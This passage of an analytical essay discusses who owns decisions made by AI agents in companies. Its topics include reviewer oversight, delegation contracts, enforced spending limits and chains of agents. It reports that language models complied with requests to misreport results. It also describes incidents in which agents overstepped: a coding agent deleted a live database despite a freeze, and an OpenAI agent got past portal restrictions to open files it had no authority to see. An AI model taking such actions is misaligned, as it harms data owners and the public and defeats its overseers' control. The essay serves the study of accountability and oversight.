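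Experienced people are less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but they often still do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists AI suggestions about breast scans, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced were correct about 20% of the time and the very experienced about 45%. A company should therefore get better decisions if it puts its most knowledgeable people in charge of exceptions, but even experts can follow a wrong proposal when they would probably have decided correctly without it.

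### Forty exceptions a day

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The service manager has six minutes for each of her 40 daily exceptions.

**Power to intervene.** She can refuse any of the 40 payments, so she seems to meet this condition. But the AI agent may already have told the customer to expect the money. Refusing would then break that promise, which makes her power less useful than it looks. In the other 960 cases, she can change the agent's limits or suspend it, but she can't stop an individual payment.

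**Access to relevant information.** In six minutes she can open the complaint and the order record and look at a photograph of the receipt. If she sees only the agent's summary, extra time won't help much. An agent that has misread the purchase date will use the wrong date in both its summary and its proposal, so the two will agree. She needs at least one piece of evidence that hasn't passed through the agent.

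**Self-control.** She has to be able to reach her own judgment and act on it, which gets harder as she tires over a day of cases. Tomašev and colleagues think it is crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. A general figure is unlikely to fit both simple refunds and suspected fraud, so the retailer would have to measure its own.

**Fitting intentions.** The service manager must want to prevent wrong payments. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring manager who is allowed to ignore an AI system's scores but is also responsible for finishing the task quickly. The service manager is in a similar position if her bonus depends on reply times. She could have the power, the file and the energy to check each claim and still approve it because the queue is long.

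Sterz and colleagues add that an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, but that effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. This distinction is useful for questions of ownership because a bad overseer can still be responsible. A manager who has time to open the files but approves everything unread is a bad overseer, and she is responsible for what she approves. A manager who gets 400 cases and a screen without purchase dates is also a bad overseer, but she couldn't have done much better.

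When a manager's review becomes a formality, ownership of the approval moves to the designers of the process if they made proper review impossible, by leaving out information or setting an unmanageable workload. If they gave her what she needed and she didn't use it, she still owns the approval. The designers may share it if they could see from the records that she wasn't checking and they did nothing about it.

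Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that the manager will gradually lose real authority. This loss is harder to judge, because a manager who trusts a good AI agent may be acting sensibly when she checks less. It seems fair to hold her responsible for choosing to trust it. But that makes her responsible for a policy towards a class of refunds, and she may have made no real decision about the particular refund that went wrong.

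### When a high approval rate means good proposals

A manager who approves 95% of an AI agent's proposals could have a good AI agent, or she could be approving them unread. If she never refuses a sound claim,

approval rate = 1 − (share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals she catches)

Two managers at different companies might each review 1,000 exceptions, which takes 25 days at 40 a day.

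| | Careful manager, good AI agent | Careless manager, poor AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong proposals | 50 | 225 |
| Wrong proposals she catches | 45 (90%) | 45 (20%) |
| Approval rate | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Wrong payments | 5 | 180 |

Both managers refuse 45 claims. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* recommends recording overrides because the records show whether decision authority exists in practice. Such records can expose a manager who never refuses anything, but these two managers would look identical in them, so the companies need other measurements.

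*Planted errors* measure the catch rate directly. Each company could add one false claim a day to the queue and block its payment. After 50 working days, the careful manager would have caught about 45 of the 50 and the careless one about 10, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine.

However, these tests can overstate how many errors a reviewer usually catches. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a target object in a series of pictures. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Planting errors makes errors more common, so it may make reviewers more attentive. That is a good reason to keep doing it, but a manager who catches 90% of errors during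 a test may catch fewer once it stops. The company can also plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and nobody at the retailer had thought of late refunds.

*Reversal rates* don't have that limitation. A second reviewer takes a random sample of approved claims, examines the original files without seeing the agent's proposal or the manager's answer, and records how many approvals should be reversed. In a sample of 200, the reviewer would expect to find about one wrong payment if the careful manager approved the claims and about 38 if the careless one did. The reviewer will also make mistakes, especially if the reviewer and the manager both learned the job from watching the same AI agent.

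A study from medicine shows why someone has to examine the cases. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that doctors overrode about half of a computer system's warnings about prescriptions. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. The override rate alone was therefore not enough to conclude that the doctors were negligent or that the warnings were useless.

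Review times are the easiest evidence to collect, since the software usually records them already. They are most useful for showing that a review can't have happened, because nobody reads a complaint, an order record and a receipt in four seconds. A long time proves much less, because the manager may have left the window open while doing something else. Spending longer on complicated claims than on simple ones is better evidence, because it suggests that she is responding to what is in them. But if a company judges managers by their review times, they will soon learn to wait before clicking.

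None of these measures shows on its own who owns a payment. A manager with a low catch rate and four-second approvals might be lazy, or she might have 400 cases a day, so the company also needs to know her workload and what her screen showed.

### A field study that could settle it

Existing experiments use invented cases and people who know they are in a study. A better test would take place in companies where AI agents already send real exceptions to managers. A random sample of the agent's proposals would skip the manager. Independent auditors, who didn't know which proposals the manager had reviewed, would then check all of them against the original files. To avoid losses, the company could hold each payment for a day so the auditors could finish first.

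The share of wrong proposals that the manager stops is

catch rate = 1 − (rate of wrong payments with review / rate without review)

For the careless manager, the rates would be 18% with review and 22.5% without, so her review removes a fifth of the errors. By a common rule of thumb, detecting that difference takes about 1,300 claims in each group, or 65 working days for one manager with 40 exceptions a day. The auditors would also have to count the sound claims she refused, since a manager who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate. A study of many managers would need more claims in total but could run over the same few months.

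The companies would also randomly vary the conditions of review. Some managers would get 20 exceptions a day and others 40. Some would see the original complaint and order record before the agent's proposal, and others would see only the agent's summary. A company about to introduce AI agents could test the finding of Wiles and colleagues by putting the agents on the organisation chart in half its teams and calling them tools in the rest. This would remove the biggest weakness of the subgroup result, which is that companies had chosen their own charts.

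Companies may be willing to take part in trials. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) is a registered trial at a large consulting firm in which employees create AI agents trained on their own knowledge. The firm randomises whether they get recognition and promotion opportunities for doing so. The trial doesn't test labels or review, but it shows that a large employer will randomise how its staff work with AI agents.

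If managers with 20 cases and the original files caught most errors, while those with 40 cases and summaries caught few, the people who set the workload and designed the screen would bear much of the responsibility for the errors the second group missed. If catch rates varied widely among managers with the same time and information, more of the responsibility would stay with the individual managers. If almost no one caught the errors even with 20 cases and the original files, the companies could no longer treat a manager's approval as the decision.

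## Can a manager authorise in advance what an AI agent will start?

When an AI agent pays refunds without approval for each one, the last decision a person makes beforehand is to grant the agent's mandate. If a mandate can cover what the agent later does, whoever granted it owns the results. Otherwise, some of the agent's actions fall outside anyone's decision, and a person owns at most the choice to switch the agent on.

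People often authorise actions in advance. A manager who lets senior clerks refund up to $50 has decided about refunds she will never hear of. She can do this without picturing each customer, as long as her description is clear enough to sort future cases into those she allows and those she forbids. Problems arise when an action fits neither group, and the main disagreement is over how often AI agents take such actions.

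### A contract for the refund agent

Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes that companies write a *delegation contract* for each workflow in which an AI agent acts. The contract records the terms on which an AI system's output may become the organisation's action, and it is an internal document, not a legal agreement. He wants it in place before the agent can change records, write to outsiders or set off other consequential steps. Editing a memo with a chatbot does not require one. For irreversible financial or legal actions, he thinks a contract is necessary but not sufficient.

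The contract has six parts:

- The *purpose* defines the task narrowly, since "help with customer support" could mean almost anything.
- *Permissions* separate what the agent may read from what it may change.
- *Evidence requirements* list what the agent must have before it acts.
- *Escalation triggers* are the conditions under which it must stop and pass the case to a person.
- The *autonomy tier* fixes how far it may act by itself.
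- *Recertification* means approving the arrangement again, both periodically and whenever something important changes.

In Tier 1 (advisory), the agent drafts or recommends and a person acts. In Tier 2 (conditional automation), it carries out narrowly defined actions if the required evidence and checks are in place, and people handle the rest. In Tier 3 (delegated execution), it completes a whole class of routine actions under limits, logging and monitoring. Each move to a higher tier is a new decision, which the company can reverse. No tier quite matches the most common arrangement in the Wharton survey, in which an AI agent acts after a person approves each case.

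A short Tier 2 contract for the retailer's refund agent might look like this:

| Term | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | Ruth Hall, service manager |
| Purpose | Settle refund claims on goods bought in the last 30 days |
| Allowed | Read orders and complaints, pay refunds, email the customer about the claim |
| Forbidden | Late refunds, goodwill payments, creating other AI agents, and anything else not listed as allowed |
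| Limit per case | $200 |
| Daily total | $50,000, after which every claim goes to a person |
| Evidence before paying | Purchase date from the order system and a warehouse record of the return |
| Pass to a person | Missing or late purchase date, larger claim, suspected fraud, mention of hardship or injury |
| May suspend the agent without asking | Ruth Hall, Tom Berg (finance), Sam Price (IT) |
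| Approve again | After an incident, after any change to the model, instructions, connections or returns policy, and every three months |

The agent pays about 500 refunds on an ordinary day. If they average $80, that comes to $40,000, so the daily limit of $50,000 leaves room for a busy day. Without that limit, the retailer could lose up to $200,000 in a day.

The contract would have caught the 300 late refunds by requiring the agent to get a purchase date for each claim and send late claims to a clerk. The limit on the daily total would not have caught them, because they added only $800 a day. The contract would also have required fresh approval for the two changes that made the loss possible, IT's bypass of the old form and the service department's instruction to be quick.

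The retailer could have written a good contract before the loss without foreseeing anything unusual. Its returns policy already included the 30-day window, and somebody only had to copy it into the contract.

In Holmström's template, the accountable manager and a business owner sign every contract, and technical and risk reviewers also sign those for Tiers 2 and 3. The manager of the workflow remains the contract's only owner, so the company gets advice from several departments without dividing ownership among them. Holmström illustrates the template with a billing desk but reports no trial, so there is no evidence yet that companies with such contracts lose less money.

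### Written limits and enforced limits

A contract can't stop a payment by itself. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) presents a prototype in which an AI agent can propose a payment but not make one. Separate software checks the proposal against the mandate, limits and approvals on file, without considering the agent's reasons for proposing it. If everything matches, the software issues a single-use permission for exactly that payment.

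They tested the prototype on 48 invented cases from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Eight were proper payments, and 36 were attempts to get an improper one through, for example by changing the recipient or using an expired mandate. (The other four tested what happened when a service the agent had paid for never arrived.)

| Arrangement | Improper payments let through, out of 36 | Proper payments let through, out of 8 |
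| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent pays directly | 36 | 8 |
| The software that runs the agent also does the checking | 20 | 8 |
| Separate software checks and permits each payment | 0 | 8 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because no language model took part and Gong and colleagues expected all-or-nothing results, since a compulsory check either exists or doesn't. They say the tests show that the mechanism works, but not that it would be effective in a real company.

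Even so, the design makes ownership easier to assign. If the retailer's payment system refuses any refund without a recent purchase date, nobody has to work out whether the agent understood the returns policy. A late refund that got through would be traced to whoever built or switched off the check. But software can enforce only rules that someone can state exactly, such as the date check. It will also enforce a bad mandate, which is why Gong and colleagues still require a named person to answer for it.

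### When one AI agent delegates to another

A refund agent might ask a second AI agent to examine photographs of damaged goods, and that agent might pass some of the photographs to a third agent run by another company. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each handoff should explicitly transfer authority and responsibility, with clear roles and boundaries.

Tomašev and colleagues base their main worry on the *zone of indifference*, a term from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without stopping to think. For an AI model, this covers nearly anything that its safety training and standing instructions don't rule out. A small misunderstanding at the start of a long chain of agents can therefore reach the end without any agent questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to challenge an ambiguous request, or have a person verify it, even when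 no rule forbids the request. They offer this as a framework to guide future technical standards, not as a tested system.

Someone has to keep track of authority along the chain, or spending limits can multiply. Suppose the refund agent, which has a daily limit of $50,000, creates three helpers with the same permissions. If each helper has its own limit, the retailer can lose $200,000 a day, although no one approved more than $50,000. All four agents should share one limit. If Ruth Hall's contract allowed helpers on those terms, she would own their payments just as she owns the first agent's.

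### Authority that changes with the evidence

A mandate doesn't have to stay fixed. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* describes a way to adjust an AI system's influence as evidence about its reliability comes in. The organisation combines the AI system's recommendation with one from a method it has already validated:

action taken = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × validated recommendation

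where α, between 0 and 1, is the authority the AI system has at that moment. If the AI system recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares, the validated method recommends 40%, and α is 0.25, the fund puts in 45%. The AI system's stated confidence is not enough to raise α, because the policy relies mainly on outside evidence of how well it has performed.

The paper tests this adaptive policy in simulations, against five simpler policies, and on historical market data. In the simulations, the adaptive policy scored highest when the AI system was fragile, improving or good. When the AI system was persistently poor, a simpler rule that returned at once to the validated method did better. All the policies were scored on the objective that the adaptive policy is designed to maximise, which gave it some advantage. It also becomes clear fairly soon whether a market forecast was right, which is often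 not true of a decision to give a refund.

A refund is hard to blend in this way, but the retailer could start with a limit of $50 and raise it as checks show that the agent is reliable. As a rule of thumb, if *n* random checks find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After 300 checks without an error, which take about eight working days at 40 a day, the manager could be fairly sure that the agent gets fewer than 1% of cases wrong.

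Someone also has to own changes to the limit. If software raises the limit by itself, whoever approved the rule for raising it has authorised future limits as well as future refunds. Holmström would have a person approve each increase in autonomy. That seems worth a short delay, though software can safely lower a limit at any time without approval.

### What a goal leaves open

One argument against authorising in advance is that a manager who gives an AI agent a goal may not foresee how the agent will pursue it. If the retailer could list every action for every complaint, it could use ordinary software. It uses an agent because customers describe their problems in too many ways to list, so the agent's instructions have to include some goals. The agent could then pursue a goal such as resolving complaints quickly by methods the manager would have rejected if anyone had described them to her.

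Goals also affect the people who set them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues showed participants ten rolls of a die and paid them one US cent for each point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways. In the second, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar.

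| Method | What the participant specified | Participants who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting in person | Each number | 95% |
| Rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | One of three sets of past reports to learn from | About 50% |
| A goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The 15% looks slightly worse than it should, because anyone who set the seven-position dial below full accuracy counted as at least a partial cheater. The main findings also held when the researchers used the reported numbers instead of these categories.

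In this part of the research, a simple algorithm inflated the reports by the amount the dial setting called for, so no AI system misread a goal. The worry is instead that people asked for more dishonesty when they didn't have to spell it out. A manager under pressure to cut complaint times might prefer a goal to a rule for the same reason, because setting a goal spares her from writing down an instruction she wouldn't want to sign.

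Managers usually instruct AI agents in words, however, and the results were milder when participants did this in a third study. About a quarter of those writing instructions for a language model asked for some cheating, much as with rules, and participants asked human helpers to cheat about as often. But the language models complied more often than the human helpers. Across this die-roll study and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll study and 60% in the tax study.

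Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about honesty and fairness worked less well. This supports listing forbidden actions, as in Holmström's contract, and suggests that a statement of company values is a poor substitute.

Social disapproval may do little to discourage delegation. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that participants facing a language model's decision behaved about as considerately when someone had chosen to delegate the decision as when the model had taken over at random. This result is about how people respond to delegation, so it doesn't contradict what Köbis and colleagues found about the people who delegate.

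Vague goals therefore make harm more likely, but someone still owns that harm. A participant who turned the dial to profit could guess what would follow. The service manager didn't want to cheat anyone, but she could probably have guessed too if a colleague had asked her how the agent would get faster.

### Competence at the next step

A manager needs evidence that an agent can do the work to have good grounds for granting it a mandate, but Holmström himself explains why such evidence can mislead. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which GPT-4 helped management consultants work faster and better on some tasks but made them less accurate on another that lay outside its abilities. The researchers call the line between the two kinds of task a *jagged frontier* because it is uneven and hard to see beforehand. Holmström concludes that success at one step of a workflow is weak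 evidence about the next, even if both steps appear on the same screen.

The 300 clean checks illustrate the difficulty. Suppose late claims make up 1% of all cases, and the agent gets a fifth of them wrong but handles everything else correctly. A random sample of 300 cases will contain about three late claims, and there is a 55% chance that it will contain no errors. The manager could then raise the limit with almost no evidence about how the agent handles late claims. To be as sure about them as about refunds in general, she would have to check 300 late claims, which would take a month to come in at ten a day. She could do that for one kind of claim that worried her, but not for every rare kind, and certainly not for kinds she hadn't thought of.

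People sometimes grant an AI agent authority without noticing. Holmström describes how an agent might draft replies in the window an employee uses to send them. The company adds a button that sends a draft with one click, and later lets routine drafts go out automatically. The agent has moved from advising to acting, although the only decisions people made were about changes to the interface.

One answer to these problems is a *closed* mandate, like the one in Ruth Hall's contract, which forbids everything it doesn't list. In theory, this covers every action, but it also creates more exceptions. If 10% of the retailer's 1,000 daily cases went to a person instead of 4%, handling them would take ten hours a day instead of four, too much for one manager.

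A closed mandate also works only if something can detect that a case lies outside it. Separate software can check a purchase date or an amount. But the contract also requires the agent to pass on any claim that mentions hardship, and the agent has to recognise hardship in a customer's own words. If it fails, it will treat the claim as routine and take an action the manager has forbidden. This is a failure of enforcement that she could not have fixed by writing a better rule.

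### Three incidents

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin wrote publicly that he had declared a freeze and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent therefore exceeded a clear mandate, but the mandate was unenforced because the agent still had the access it needed to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, called the deletion unacceptable, and announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. So the provider accepted ownership, although Lemkin was the one using the agent. That seems right, because Lemkin had given a plain order and Replit was best placed to separate the databases.

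The retailer whose AI system sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers had a different problem, because its mandate was vague or wrong. Entrepreneur attributes the mistake to the instructions, which the system apparently followed. The mandate also apparently lacked a useful limit on volume. The system sent an average of 50 messages a minute, so a rule that paused it after 500 messages would have stopped it in about ten minutes and spared 97% of the customers.

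No one in the published account accepts ownership of the decision. An employee wrote the instructions, but somebody else may have let that employee connect an AI system to the whole customer list without a test. The story comes second-hand from a vendor's executive, so it can illustrate a weak mandate but is limited evidence about one. The same executive's story of the device listed at an 85% discount is similar. The price stayed up for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered. A minimum price in the mandate would have blocked the listing.

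The Australian case is more serious and better documented. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened files it had no authority to see. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that its models had been trying to look up answers but "took actions we did not intend".

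On that account, the agent exceeded its mandate, because someone had authorised the research but not the method. OpenAI's statement does not make clear whether the company had forbidden such methods and failed to enforce the ban, or had given the agent a goal without saying how to reach it. If OpenAI set only a goal, the mandate was vague, and "we did not intend" is a weak defence, because an agent that meets a barrier while looking for an answer may well try to get round it. Whether a court would call the harm foreseeable is a separate matter. OpenAI acknowledged the models as its own, which comes close to accepting ownership as an organisation, but it did not name a person who had authorised the task.

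The decision to tell the Australian government had nothing to do with the agent's mandate. The breach happened in June, but Cyprus Mail reports that OpenAI didn't notify the government until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

People at OpenAI may be less responsible for the agent's access in June if nobody could have authorised or foreseen it. But once they knew about the incident, they decided when to tell the government, so how much of the delay they are responsible for depends on when they found out, not on how unpredictable the agent was.

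A delegation contract could also assign that decision in advance. Holmström's template names who may suspend the agent, but not who must tell the people affected, or by when. Ruth Hall's contract has the same omission, and one more line would fix it by requiring her to tell any affected customer or outside organisation within three days of learning about a serious error.

### Records that could settle the question

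These incidents can't show how often a mandate covers what an AI agent does, because they made the news only when they went badly, and outsiders have seen little of the instructions in force at the time. Better evidence would come from companies' own records, which Gong and colleagues divide into those from before an action and those from after it. Records from before include the agent's identity, the mandate, the version of the policy, the limits and the approvals. Records from after include what the agent did, whether the payment settled, whether the goods or service arrived, and how the accounts recorded it. A company needs both kinds to prove that someone authorised a payment and what happened next.

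With both, researchers could run a fairly simple test. They would collect many harmful actions by AI agents and mix them with randomly selected harmless ones. Independent reviewers would see a description of each action and the mandate in force at the time, but not the outcome, because people who know that an action ended badly tend to think it was obviously forbidden. They would mark each action as allowed, forbidden or not covered. About 100 harmful actions would be enough to estimate the share in each category to within ten percentage points, provided the companies reported all such actions.

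If the reviewers marked most of the harmful actions as forbidden, managers can authorise an agent's actions in advance and the main problem is enforcement, as it was with Replit. If they marked most as allowed, the mandates were bad, and the people who granted them own the results. If they marked a large share as not covered, that would support the view that AI agents regularly act outside anyone's decision. The researchers would then need to compare open mandates with closed ones to see whether the uncovered actions came from the nature of AI agents or from managers who had specified too little.

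If three careful reviewers read the same mandate and can't agree whether it allowed a refund, the manager who wrote it hadn't really decided the matter, whatever she intended.
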